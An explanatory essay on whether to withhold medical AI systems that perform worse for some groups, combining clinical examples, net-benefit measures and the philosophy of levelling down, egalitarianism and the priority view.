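# Is it ever right to withhold a beneficial AI system because it works better for some people than for others?

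## What is the choice when an AI system works better for some people than for others?

AI systems that read medical scans, transcribe speech or answer questions seldom work equally well for everyone. For example, a skin cancer detector trained mostly on photographs of pale skin may miss more cancers on dark skin. Such a difference between groups is a performance gap. Performance gaps have become a recognised risk of AI, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, gives them their own category.

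The choice is hard because a system that works better for some people than for others often does a great deal of good. Whoever decides on the detector's release (a company, a hospital, a regulator) may have to choose between keeping it from everyone, so that cancers it would have caught go unfound, and offering it to everyone, so that most of the benefit goes to people with pale skin. Philosophers have long argued over a more general form of this choice. They use the term "levelling down" for reducing an inequality by making the better-off worse off and nobody better off, and they disagree about whether there is anything to be said for it.

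### What a gap is and where it comes from

Consider a system that flags people who probably have a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it finds, so if 100 people have melanoma and it flags 85 of them, its sensitivity is 85%. A false alarm is a flag on a healthy person. Most such systems produce a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system flags a person. Lowering that cut-off finds more cancers but also flags more healthy people. Sensitivity therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a system that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%. A system can perform differently between groups on either measure.

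The most familiar reason an AI system works worse for some people is a shortage of examples. Google's DermAssist, a phone app for identifying skin conditions, grew out of an algorithm that Google published in 2020. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, report that 46 of its 16,530 training samples showed the darkest of the six skin types on the scale dermatologists use. Google validated the algorithm on another 4,146 samples, one of which showed the darkest type. Since the algorithm covers 26 conditions, it had no examples of many of them on the darkest skin. Google has indicated that it gathered more data before it launched the app. Part of the shortage arises because some skin conditions are rarer in dark-skinned people. In the United States, about 30 light-skinned people get melanoma for each dark-skinned person who does. Poorer access to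 care and justified distrust of medical research probably account for some of the rest.

Other gaps come from biological differences. Bowel cancer screening in England uses a stool test that measures traces of blood, without AI. Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) explain in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* that women with bowel cancer tend to have less blood in the sample than men, so at any given cut-off the test finds a smaller share of their cancers. More data would not change that, though a different cut-off for women might help.

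Biased labels are harder to spot. A model learns from past diagnoses and copies their mistakes. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested the effect by relabelling as healthy a random 25% of the sick patients in one group in medical image collections. They trained models on the altered labels and on the clean ones, then compared both on clean data. Where the images gave little clue to a patient's group, the altered labels did no significant damage, because the model applied to everyone what it had learned from the correctly labelled patients. Where the images did reveal the group, as chest X-rays do for age, sex and race, the model could learn a separate rule for the underdiagnosed group, and its accuracy for that group fell. A hospital with only the altered labels could not have run this comparison, because it would have tested the model against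 the same mistakes the model had learned.

Unequal care can also affect the data. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which clinics in different places send patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the same illness looks different in each place's images. The paper compares such cases with ones that have an innocent biological origin, such as the difference in breast density between men and women, and notes that the two kinds can be indistinguishable in the data. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data were produced. The cause matters for a decision on release, because withholding a system until it works equally well for everyone might mean waiting two years if the problem is a shortage of photographs, but might mean never releasing it if the problem is anatomy.

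### Why a gap in the score is not yet a gap in benefit

Even a system that predicts risk perfectly can detect a larger share of cases in one group than in another. Suppose that in one town 180 people have a 50% chance of some disease and 1,000 have a 1% chance, while in another town 20 people have a 50% chance and 1,000 have a 1% chance. The system gives everyone the correct risk, and doctors investigate anyone above 10%. On average, they find 90 of the 100 cases in the first town but only 10 of the 20 in the second, so sensitivity, the share of cases found, is 90% in one town and 50% in the other. To make these figures match, the doctors would have to investigate people at 1% risk in the second town or turn away people at 50% risk in the first.

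In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine tests whose results are split by group. They consider several simple ways in which groups can differ, for instance in their risk factors, in how common the disease is, or in how it shows itself. In none of these settings is the best possible predictor guaranteed to perform equally well, on average, for every group. They recommend a further check, which reweights the whole population to resemble one group, say in its risk factors, and then tests whether the system still does worse for that group than for the reweighted population. A badly fitted model can pass this check, however. And if the data misrepresent the people whom the system will serve, a model can look accurate for every group and still fail one of them in use.

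What a patient cares about is whether the system leaves them better off, and there is a way of measuring that. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, define the subgroup net benefit of a system for a group of $N$ people as

$$sNB = 1 - \pi + \frac{\lambda}{N}\left(TP - \frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right)$$

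Here $\pi$ is the share of the group who have the disease or will get it, so $1-\pi$ is the group's baseline with no system and no treatment. $TP$ counts the true cases flagged and $FP$ the false alarms. $\lambda$ measures how well the treatment works, from 0 for useless to 1 for a complete cure. $t$ is the risk at which treating someone becomes worthwhile, and it determines how much a false alarm counts against a true case flagged. If $t$ is 15%, a false alarm cancels about 0.18 of a true case flagged.

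They applied this to a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors can offer those people a lifestyle programme. The data covered 477,558 people in the UK, 94% of them white. The figures below are net benefit per 10,000 people, and a figure of 10,000 would mean the whole group was free of the disease.

| Group | Nobody referred | Model in use | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
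| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The model was worse for the minority groups by one common measure, because the risks it gave them were too extreme. Those groups still gained the most because they had the most diabetes to prevent, and the gap between the white and Asian groups shrank by 48. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tried a policy that ignores risk and refers a random 5% of people. That policy narrowed the gap by 25, but it did so by harming both groups with false alarms. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) contains the same warning about comparisons between old and new versions of a system, where the gap can shrink while results for a group get worse.

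Net benefit depends on assumptions about the treatment and on whether patients receive it. Being flagged by the system does not help a patient who cannot get an appointment. In *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, Sullivan (2026) therefore argues that an ethical evaluation should cover the whole care pathway and that obligations on subgroup performance should be set in advance.

### The options

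Vandersluis and Savulescu describe three options for a developer. Withholding, which they call delayed deployment, keeps the system from everyone until it works well for all groups, or permanently if it never does. Full release, which they call expedited deployment, offers it to everyone despite the gap. Google did this with DermAssist in Europe in 2021, when it released the app to people of all skin tones. Selective deployment offers the system only to the groups for whom it works well, while the others keep their existing care. Vandersluis and Savulescu favour selective deployment in some circumstances, arguing that it spares one group harm without denying help to another.

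*Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) adds another option, mitigated deployment, in which everyone gets the system but the clinic adds safeguards for the groups it serves worse, such as a clinician who works alongside it, and keeps checking the results after release. The last option is equalisation, which closes the gap by improving the system's performance for the worse-served group, but this takes money or time, or lowers accuracy elsewhere. Equalisation seldom fully replaces the other options, because collecting data takes years and somebody still has to choose one of them in the meantime.

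To judge any option, we need to know what each group gets if the system is not used. In Google's 2020 results, the skin algorithm did no worse than dermatologists and better than general practitioners and nurses. The same app, with the same error rate, could therefore improve care for a patient who would otherwise see a nurse but not for one who could easily see a dermatologist. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that nobody outside Google has enough information to tell whether DermAssist has helped or harmed dark-skinned people with melanoma.

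People often don't compare how patients fare with a system to how they fare without it. *EthicsMH* (2025), a set of questions that tests language models on ethics in mental health care, includes a case about a diagnostic tool that works less well for non-white patients. The choices are to deploy it as it is, to delay until better data arrive, to add human oversight for non-white patients only, or to tell users about the bias. The preferred answer is to delay, on the ground that this minimises potential harm to underserved groups. That reasoning leaves out how well those patients fare without the tool. If human clinicians do worse for them than the tool does, delay harms the people it is meant to protect.

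Some reasons for withholding a system are unrelated to performance gaps between groups. The system may be unsafe for every group, or a few users may be able to use it to harm other people. We can identify these reasons by asking whether they would remain if the system worked equally well for everybody. If a reason would remain, it concerns safety or misuse, and the debate over levelling down doesn't bear on it.

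### An example in numbers

In this invented example, 900 people in group A and 100 people in group B have a certain cancer each year. Clinicians working unaided find 60% of the cancers in A and 50% of those in B. An AI system finds 85% of the cancers in A. In B, it finds 60% in Case 1, 50% in Case 2 and 40% in Case 3. After two more years of data collection, it would find 85% in A and 80% in B. The example assumes that false alarms are equally common throughout, and that finding a cancer is worth the same to anyone who has one.

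| | Found in A (of 900) | Found in B (of 100) | Total found | Change in B from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, clinicians alone | 540 | 50 | 590 | |
| AI, Case 1 | 765 | 60 | 825 | +10 |
| AI, Case 2 | 765 | 50 | 815 | 0 |
| AI, Case 3 | 765 | 40 | 805 | −10 |
| AI after two more years of data | 765 | 80 | 845 | +30 |

Compared with the baseline, group B gains in Case 1, is unaffected in Case 2 and is harmed in Case 3. In Case 1 the AI finds 225 more cancers each year in group A and ten more in group B. In Case 2 A gains just as much, while B neither gains nor loses. In Case 3 the AI misses ten cancers a year in group B that clinicians would have caught. Someone who looked only at the AI's test results, where the gap between the groups is 25 percentage points in Case 1, 35 in Case 2 and 45 in Case 3, might take the cases for milder and more serious forms of one problem.

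Withholding the system in Case 1 leaves both groups worse off. It narrows the gap from 25 points to ten, since clinicians working alone already find a smaller share of B's cancers than of A's, but 235 more cancers are missed each year, ten of them in B. In Case 2 only A loses, and nobody in B is better off. Both are pure levelling down, unless withholding does B some further good, for instance by making the developer collect the missing data sooner. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) describes a real counterpart, a prognostic algorithm for breast cancer trained only on women's records. Giving women less accurate predictions, or withholding the algorithm from them, could make men and women equal but would not help any men.

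In case 3, withholding the system does make somebody better off, because it saves ten people in group B each year from a missed cancer. Anyone who objects to withholding it has to weigh those ten against the 225 people in group A whose cancers would be missed without it. Releasing the system would still catch 215 more cancers a year overall, but people dispute whether the total should decide the matter when the losers are already the worst off. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues, about medical AI in general, that better aggregate outcomes are not sufficient if those left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already suffer structural injustice. Group B may well be such a group, since its detection rate is already lower at baseline.

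The example counts cancers by group, so it doesn't show which individuals gain or lose. In Case 2, the AI and the clinicians would each find 50 cancers in B, but not necessarily the same 50. If they differ and the AI replaces the clinicians, some people in B lose a diagnosis and others gain one. If the AI works alongside the clinicians, and they act on whatever either finds, nobody has to lose a diagnosis and the total may rise above 50. So which case a real system falls into depends partly on how a hospital uses it.

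## Is an outcome ever better because nobody gets the benefit?

Withholding the detector in Case 2 means that 225 fewer cancers are found in group A each year, and group B gains nothing. Few people would choose it. But it leaves the two groups closer together, and someone who cares about equality might think this counts for something, even if not enough to justify withholding the detector. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995), that this view is much harder to defend than it looks. Most of the later debate on levelling down starts from that lecture.

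### Parfit's lecture

Parfit compares outcomes that contain the same people, and gives each person a number for how well off they are. Each unit stands for an equal benefit, so someone who rises from 9 to 10 gains as much as someone who rises from 99 to 100. Money doesn't work this way, since an extra pound usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. He also assumes that nobody deserves more than anybody else or has a prior claim on the goods.

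Parfit points out that people who believe in equality can mean different things by it. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality, but for some other moral reason, usually justice, and they object to how an inequality came about. Parfit imagines that we are about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. A telic egalitarian has a reason to gather them up and start again. A deontic egalitarian may have none, because nobody has been treated unfairly. The distinction also matters for performance gaps, which can come from anatomy or from neglect. A telic egalitarian regrets the bowel cancer test's lower sensitivity in women just as much as a gap that exists because nobody collected photographs of dark skin. A deontic egalitarian may object only to the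 second gap, because it came from neglect.

A sensible telic egalitarian can't value only equality, since equality alone gives her no reason to prefer everyone doing well to everyone doing equally badly. Most telic egalitarians are therefore pluralists, who also think it better when people get more benefit and weigh the two values against each other. A pluralist would normally prefer a world with half the people at 199 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 150. But she would normally prefer everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200, although the average in the unequal world is half a point higher. Parfit concedes that pluralists have no formula for the cases in between and have to use their judgement.

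Inequality also has bad effects, such as envy, or the power that it gives some people over others. To test whether people object to inequality apart from these effects, Parfit describes a Divided World, whose two halves don't know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The unequal version has the higher average, 150, but we may still think it worse. Envy and domination can't explain that, so if inequality does, it must be bad in itself. Deontic egalitarians can't say so, because nobody in the Divided World has wronged anybody. The philosopher Richard Norman said he didn't know how to judge a case so cut off from any social setting. Parfit replied, in a shorter version of the lecture called *Equality and Priority* (1997), that we can easily see that 100 and 200 is better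 than 100 and 50, so the case's abstractness can't be what stops us from judging it.

The Levelling Down Objection is aimed at the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that is true, removing inequality must be in one way a change for the better, however it happens. Suppose a natural disaster strips the better-off of everything extra they had, leaving them as badly off as everyone else. A telic egalitarian has to welcome this in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Blinding the sighted, without using their eyes to help the blind, would also be in one way an improvement. Parfit contrasts this with taking one eye from each sighted person and giving it to a blind one. He is inclined to accept that policy, at least in a simplified case involving newborn twins, because the blind twin gains sight. Many people see nothing good in equality that comes without such a gain.

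Parfit rejects the claim that blinding the sighted would be good in any way. That claim is much weaker than the claim that we should blind them, which hardly any egalitarian accepts. Pluralists can reject the stronger claim because they value sight as well as equality, so showing that levelling down is wrong overall doesn't refute them. Likewise, an egalitarian who says she would release the detector in Case 2 hasn't answered Parfit. She still has to say whether she sees anything to regret in the release, apart from the fact that group B didn't gain from it.

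Parfit calls a pluralist who would always release the detector in such a case a Moderate, and he doesn't think her view is empty. A Strong Egalitarian, by contrast, thinks that more inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when everyone gains. If everyone starts at 100, a Moderate thinks it is an improvement for half the people to rise to 200. But she may think it is a change for the worse if half rise to 200 while the rest fall to 70, even though the gains are more than three times the losses. Equality therefore affects her choices, but only when someone loses. In 1991 Parfit judged that the objection has "great force" but isn't decisive.

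### Can anything be worse if it is worse for nobody?

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion that Parfit finds hard to believe. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair that some are blind when others aren't. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection persuades people mostly because they assume, usually without saying so, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it isn't worse for anyone in any respect. He calls this assumption the Slogan and tries to show that it is false.

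One of his counterexamples comes from Parfit's work. A generation can have children now and use up its natural resources, or it can wait a few years, conserve the resources, and have children who will live better. Children conceived later would be different people, so living for today harms nobody. The parents are better off, the children they have would not otherwise exist, and the children they might have had never exist. The Slogan therefore implies that living for today can't be the worse policy, but most people are sure that it is.

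To argue that the Slogan can fail even where our choices don't affect who gets born, Temkin describes two afterlives with the same people in them. In one, saints and sinners both fare as they deserve. In the other, the saints are no worse off but the sinners do even better than the saints. This seems bad, though it is bad for nobody. The economist and philosopher John Broome replied that it is bad for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin then imagines sinners alone enjoying an eternity better than any saint would deserve. If there is an injustice here and it must be bad for someone, that can only be the sinners, which is hard to believe. Broome answers that without saints there is no injustice, because desert concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Temkin objects that it would then be equally just for everyone to lead a great life, for everyone to lead a wretched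 one, or for decent people to do well while thugs do badly.

These examples seriously weaken the Slogan, but they don't show that inequality is one of the exceptions to it. Someone may think undeserved bliss for murderers is bad and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Parfit grants that an outcome might be better in some way though it benefits nobody, for instance because people told the truth or kept their promises. He says the objection assumes only that it would be in no way better if everyone suffered misfortunes that made them all equally badly off. He also rejects the idea that inequality is always bad for the people at the bottom. If it were, a famine in America before anyone had crossed the Atlantic could have made Europeans better off.

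Temkin foresaw that his opponents might give up the Slogan and keep the objection, and he thought this would leave them with very little, since "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". That is fair, but much the same applies to his own insistence that unfairness is bad even when removing it helps nobody. Parfit's 2012 paper also offers an explanation of why we might think so. It suggests that when we thought wealth should be more equally spread, we may have cared all along about the people who had too little, and mistaken that concern for one with equality. Partly for this reason, Parfit recommends the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Temkin, following an argument by Ingmar Persson, has a good reply to anyone who adopts that view because they distrust values that aren't good for anybody. If the same benefit improves the world more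 when a worse-off person gets it, then the goodness of an outcome already depends on something besides how much people gain.

### A good that always loses

Many egalitarians accept that levelling down is good in one way and don't find this troubling. Voorhoeve (2020), writing about inequalities in health, compares a case where one of two patients dies with a case where both die. He argues that it is clearly better overall for one to live, even though this involves some unfairness between them, and he sees no difficulty in accepting both claims.

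The bioethicist Dan Brock argued that equal health outcomes would be a problematic goal even if we could achieve them, because of levelling down, and that people who aim at them won't always support improving the position of the worst off. In Case 1, for example, releasing the detector helps group B, which starts out worse off, but it also widens the gap, so someone who aims at equal detection has a reason to oppose it. Norheim (2009), in *A note on Brock*, accepts that equality and priority to the worst off can conflict in this way, but argues that levelling down is never good all things considered, though equality often is. He suggests measuring a population's health with an index that reflects both average health and how unequally it is distributed, and that can give extra weight to the least healthy. He argues that such an index never favours levelling down, though he thinks its properties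 need more thorough investigation.

This settles what a health service should do in Norheim's cases, but it doesn't answer Parfit's objection. Parfit says in his 2012 paper that we can reject a theory for making implausible claims about which facts make outcomes better, even if its overall rankings are fine. An index that subtracts something for inequality does so even when the inequality harms nobody, and Parfit finds that subtraction hard to accept.

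There is also a limit on how much a pluralist can subtract for inequality. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that, on one way of measuring how bad inequality is, the objection forces even pluralists to give it minimal weight. A limit arises if we add up the gaps between every pair of people. Take 1,001 people at the same level and raise one of them by one unit. Total well-being goes up by one, and there are now 1,000 gaps of one unit each. An egalitarian who doesn't want to call this a change for the worse can count each gap for at most a thousandth of a unit. Among a million people, she can count it for at most about a millionth. These small weights still add up, because an unequal population contains many gaps. At the maximum weight, a large Divided World with half at 100 and half at 200 is only as good as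 a world where everyone is at 125. A world where everyone is at 140 is therefore better than the Divided World, so Moderates can accept the limit and still sometimes prefer an equal world with less total well-being.

According to one version of the levelling down objection, telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, must think that we sometimes ought to reduce inequality even though nobody gains. The usual reply is to add other values to the theory, but *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that this is inadequate. Adding other values doesn't guarantee that they will outweigh equality, and a pluralist who gives equality enough weight will sometimes have to recommend levelling down.

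### Can equality be redefined so that the problem never arises?

Conditional egalitarians hold that equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits somebody. Blinding the sighted benefits nobody, so on this view there is nothing good about it. Andrew Mason first formulated the view. Nils Holtug argues in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007) that it doesn't plausibly escape the levelling-down objection.

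Suppose one person is at 100 and another at 200. If the better-off person falls to 100, a conditional egalitarian sees nothing good in the change. If she falls to 101 and the other person rises to 101, equality counts in full because somebody has gained one unit. Yet the two results differ by only one unit for each person. The value that equality adds isn't good for anyone either, because the one-unit gain has already been counted as a benefit. If it was mysterious how equality could be good beyond what it does for people, it is just as mysterious here. *Positional conditional egalitarianism* finds inconsistencies in Holtug's refined formulation of the view, and proposes adding that a distribution must count the same if people swap places in it. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't explain why one unit should matter so much.

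The condition also offers little protection in practice, because almost any policy benefits somebody. In Case 2, any patients in group B whose cancers only the clinicians would have caught are better off if the AI is withheld. Their gain satisfies the condition, even though group B as a whole gains nothing.

On Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen's "common good" conception, the principle of equality itself favours states in which everyone is better off over states in which everyone is worse off. A purely structural conception, by contrast, concerns only the pattern of distribution. Equality on the common good conception never calls for levelling down, so other values don't have to override it. Case 1 fits this well, since release makes both groups better off. The drawback is that "equality" now includes a concern for how well people do, which pluralists list separately. Subramanian's *Equality,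 Priority, and Distributional Judgements* (2021) draws on their work and concludes that levelling down is a difficulty only for people who value only equality. This is right about overall rankings, but someone who shares Parfit's doubt will still ask what is good about an equal pattern in a case where it helps nobody.

### What inequality does to people

In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) argues that Parfit's division between telic and deontic views leaves out the best kind of egalitarian. He doubts that an arithmetical pattern is valuable in itself, and thinks inequality is bad because of how it makes people live together. It marks some of them as inferior, puts them under the power of others and wears away their self-respect. This can happen without anyone doing wrong, as when an earthquake leaves one group at another's mercy. But it does require that the groups have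 something to do with each other, so O'Neill sees no reason of equality to prefer 140 for everyone in the Divided World. He thinks we could still prefer it out of special concern for the worse off.

O'Neill does find something good in many cases of levelling down. He compares two societies. One is affluent but full of servility and domination, with half the people at 150 and half at 100. The other is classless, with everyone at 99. He argues that the classless society is better in one way, and that an egalitarian could even prefer it overall. Part of its value lies in what people gain from it, such as self-respect, and part is impersonal. When equality brings no such improvement, he sees nothing good in it. His example is a society where everyone is at 75 and two groups take turns oppressing each other.

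This account usefully specifies what to look for, but it relies on what O'Neill calls a "deep social fact", that less inequality almost always brings better relations between people. That is plausible for inequalities in wealth and class, which shape nearly all of how people deal with one another, but much less obvious for a skin cancer detector that is more sensitive for some people than for others.

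O'Neill also denies that deontic egalitarians escape the levelling-down objection. If justice gives them a reason to bring about equality, he argues, it may give them a reason to do so by levelling down. Parfit had suggested they could reply that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of the others, but no claim to have the others brought down. O'Neill thinks that hardly counts as egalitarianism. He may be right, but the position is coherent and probably close to what many doctors believe.

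### Would any of these views justify withholding the detector?

For a pluralist, the answer depends on how much a gap matters. Suppose she adds up the cancers found and subtracts something for each percentage point of the gap between the groups. In Case 2, release widens the gap by 25 points, so she would prefer withholding only if she thought avoiding one point of gap was worth more than nine found cancers. In Case 1, release finds 235 more cancers and widens the gap by only 15 points, so she would need a figure of nearly 16. A Moderate must give the gap far less weight. If we treat each patient as having their group's chance of detection, and add up the gaps between every pair of patients as before, a Moderate can count a point of gap for at most about 0.9 cancers. She could then regret the wider gap in Case 2 about as much as 23 missed cancers and still release the detector. Only a Strong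 Egalitarian could withhold it, and in Case 1 withholding would leave ten more people in group B undiagnosed each year.

Even the Moderate's regret depends on whether she compares people or groups. Parfit's principle is about people, whereas a detection rate describes a group. Each patient's cancer is either found or missed, so we can count the pairs of patients in which one's cancer was found and the other's was missed.

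| | Baseline | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 590 | 825 | 815 |
| Cancers missed | 410 | 175 | 185 |
| Gap between groups (points) | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Unequal pairs of patients | 241,900 | 144,375 | 150,775 |

Releasing the detector widens the gap between the groups but, by this count, reduces the inequality between patients, because far fewer of them have a missed cancer. If doctors found only one case in ten of some disease, though, a somewhat better detector would at first increase the number of unequal pairs. So a telic egalitarian who sees anything good in withholding the detector has to think that people's chances of detection, or the groups' averages, should be equal. Someone could hold either view, but people usually worry about gaps between groups because such gaps so often come from unfair treatment, and that is a deontic reason.

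A deontic egalitarian who wanted to withhold the detector would have to say that releasing it wrongs group B. This is plausible if the developer could easily have collected the missing photographs and didn't bother. But group B's complaint is then that the developer failed to serve them, and withholding the detector doesn't serve them either. The complaint supports equalisation, but it supports withholding only if that would make the developer improve the detector for group B sooner, and someone with no views about equality could accept that argument too.

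On O'Neill's account, a hospital would need evidence that releasing the system damages relations between the groups, for example because people in B come to feel that the hospital cares less about them. Wolff (2000), in *Levelling Down*, argues that levelling down is right in some special cases, even though it doesn't help the worst off, because the inequality has a symbolic meaning. A hospital with a history of treating group B badly might be such a case. Even then, withholding would have to prevent enough of the insult to justify 225 missed cancers a year, and it would leave the old ten-point gap, which may be insulting too. In Case 1, group B would also be giving up ten diagnoses a year for the sake of its own standing, and the hospital could ask people in B whether they want that.

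## How do priority to the worse off and "enough for everyone" rank the options?

Someone who sees nothing good in levelling down may still think that a missed cancer in group B matters more than one in group A, because people in B are already worse off. Parfit's priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, supports this thought without appealing to equality. Supporters of the sufficiency view think that what matters is that everyone has enough, and that gaps between people who all have enough are of no concern. A performance gap is not bad in itself on either view, so neither gives any reason to withhold the detector in Case 2. The two views can support different choices in Case 3, where releasing the detector means ten fewer detections a year in group B.

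### How the priority view works

Let $w_i$ stand for how well off person $i$ is. On the priority view, the value of an outcome is

$$V = \sum_i f(w_i)$$

where $f$ rises as $w_i$ rises, but ever more slowly. If $f$ is the square root, for example, raising someone from 9 to 16 adds one to the total, and so does raising someone from 81 to 100. Seven units near the bottom count for as much as 19 near the top. Parfit compares this with the way extra money does less for the rich, but that is only a generalisation about money, and it has exceptions. Prioritarians, as supporters of the view are known, add a moral claim about the benefits themselves, which they think count for less as people become better off.

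Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Equality versus Priority* breaks the priority view into three claims. Each person's well-being has diminishing moral value, the value of a benefit to one person doesn't depend on how anybody else is doing, and we ought to maximise the total moral value. Because comparisons with other people don't matter, the view avoids the Levelling Down Objection. If a well-off person falls from 200 to 100, her term in the sum gets smaller and no other term changes, so the change is not an improvement in any respect. Parfit compares being badly off to being high up a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down.

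Prioritarianism still favours sharing in many cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve adapt an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a parent of two teenagers must choose where the family will live. Ben will soon develop a serious disability, and treatment in the city would help him a little. His sister Ann would flourish in the suburbs. In the city, Ann's well-being would be 60 and Ben's 39, and in the suburbs hers would be 70 and his 30. A utilitarian, who maximises total well-being, would choose the suburbs, where the total is 100 rather than 99. With square-root weights the city scores 13.99 and the suburbs 13.84, so a prioritarian using them would choose the city. The same reasoning can explain why someone might prefer 140 for everyone in Parfit's Divided World to 100 for half and 200 for the rest. Square-root weights don't give the worse off enough priority for that result, but $f(w)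 = -1/w$ does.

Prioritarianism doesn't specify how steep $f$ should be, so prioritarians have to use their judgement, as pluralists do. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, describe the two limits. If a unit of well-being has the same weight whoever receives it, the result is utilitarianism. If the weight on the worse off is infinite, no gain to better-off people can justify even a tiny loss to worse-off people, which is roughly a rule of considering only the worst off.

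Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) has a good example of the problem with giving infinite weight to the worst off. One person has a well-being of 8.9 and is in serious pain, a thousand people are at 9.1 and in almost as much pain, and another thousand are at 100. We can either give the worst-off person a chocolate, which raises her to 9, or raise the thousand people at 9.1 to 100. Someone who gives the worst off infinite weight has to choose the chocolate. Crisp thinks this is almost as absurd as levelling down.

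### What a detection in group B is worth

To apply the priority view to the skin cancer detector, suppose that one detection in group B counts as $k$ detections in group A. Setting $k$ at 1 means maximising total detections, and a very large $k$ comes close to counting only group B's detections. The table shows scores for one year's results relative to withholding.

| | Full release | Selective deployment | Withholding |
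|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 225 + 10*k* | 225 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 225 − 10*k* | 225 | 0 |

In Case 1, full release ranks first at every value of $k$, and a larger $k$ increases its lead. Even someone who cared only about group B would release the detector. In Case 2, whether B gets the AI doesn't affect the score.

In Case 3, full release beats withholding until $k$ exceeds 22.5. Someone who set $k$ at 10, and so counted each cancer missed in B ten times, would still prefer full release by 125 weighted detections. But selective deployment beats both, because A keeps its 225 extra detections and B keeps its clinicians. Mitigated deployment might do better still. If a clinician also examined everyone in B, and doctors acted on whatever either the clinician or the AI found, they would find between 50 and 90 of B's cancers, depending on how many both detected. They would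 probably also raise more false alarms. So a prioritarian has a reason to withhold the detector from everyone only if $k$ is above 22.5 and the hospital has no way to treat the groups differently.

The figure of 22.5 is the 225 detections gained in A divided by the ten lost in B, so it depends on the size of each group. The next table varies the size of B but keeps the detection rates of Case 3 and the total of 1,000 patients.

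| Patients in B | Gained in A | Lost in B | *k* above which withholding beats full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 225 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 247.5 | 1 | 247.5 |

In every row, a B patient's chance of detection falls from 50% to 40%. Yet a prioritarian with $k$ at 10 would protect B from that loss if B made up half the patients, but not if it made up a tenth. For any fixed $k$, A's gains outweigh B's losses if B is small enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that priority to the worse off would protect minorities, since the people an AI system serves badly are often few. Someone who thinks it wrong to worsen B's care for A's sake, whatever the numbers, needs another principle.

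In a related example, Crisp gives a weight of 100 to raising someone from 1 to 2, a weight of 99 to the next unit, and so on down to 1. Ten people are at 1 and 15,000 people are at 98. Raising each of the ten by 50 units is worth 37,750. Giving each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate, worth one unit, is worth 45,000, so the weighted total favors the chocolates. This seems a strong objection to adding up weighted benefits without limit. It has less force against releasing the detector in Case 3, because a person in A whose cancer the AI finds gains as much as a person in B loses when the AI misses theirs. Someone can think that no number of chocolates outweighs one person's agony and still think it right to weigh some people's cancers against other people's.

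### Who counts as worse off?

So far the value of $k$ has been arbitrary. A prioritarian needs a reason to set it above 1, and a detector working less well for B isn't enough, because the priority view is about how well people's lives go.

Parfit considers whether we should give priority to people who are worse off in their lives as a whole, people who are worse off at the time, or people with the most urgent needs. To show how these can conflict, he imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for an equal number of poor people. The treatment doesn't relieve much of the pain, and everyone involved would rather have the holiday. We should pay for the treatment if urgent needs come first, but for the holidays if people with worse lives come first. Parfit doesn't think it absurd to put urgent needs first, but he sets the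 idea aside because it can mean giving smaller benefits to people who are better off.

Everyone affected in the example has an undetected cancer. If we judge how badly off people are by urgency, or by how they are doing at the time, patients in A and B are equally badly off. Then $k$ is 1, and full release in Case 3 beats withholding by 215 detections. If we judge by whole lives, $k$ is above 1 as long as people in B generally have worse lives, for instance because they are poorer or die younger.

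Many groups that AI systems serve badly are also worse off overall, but not all of them are. The stool test for bowel cancer finds a smaller share of women's cancers than of men's, yet women live longer than men on average. A prioritarian who judged who is worse off by length of life would give a man's cancer more weight than a woman's, and so would worry less about the test's gap than a utilitarian would. In arguments about AI, people often use "the worse off" to mean those the system serves worse, who may not be worse off overall.

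Applying one weight to a whole group also ignores differences within it. A hospital that applied $k$ to everyone in B would give a wealthy patient in B more weight than a destitute one in A. The formula $\sum f(w_i)$ applies to individuals, so it would give the destitute patient more weight. But whoever decides on release seldom knows much about individual patients' lives, so a group weight may be the best approximation available.

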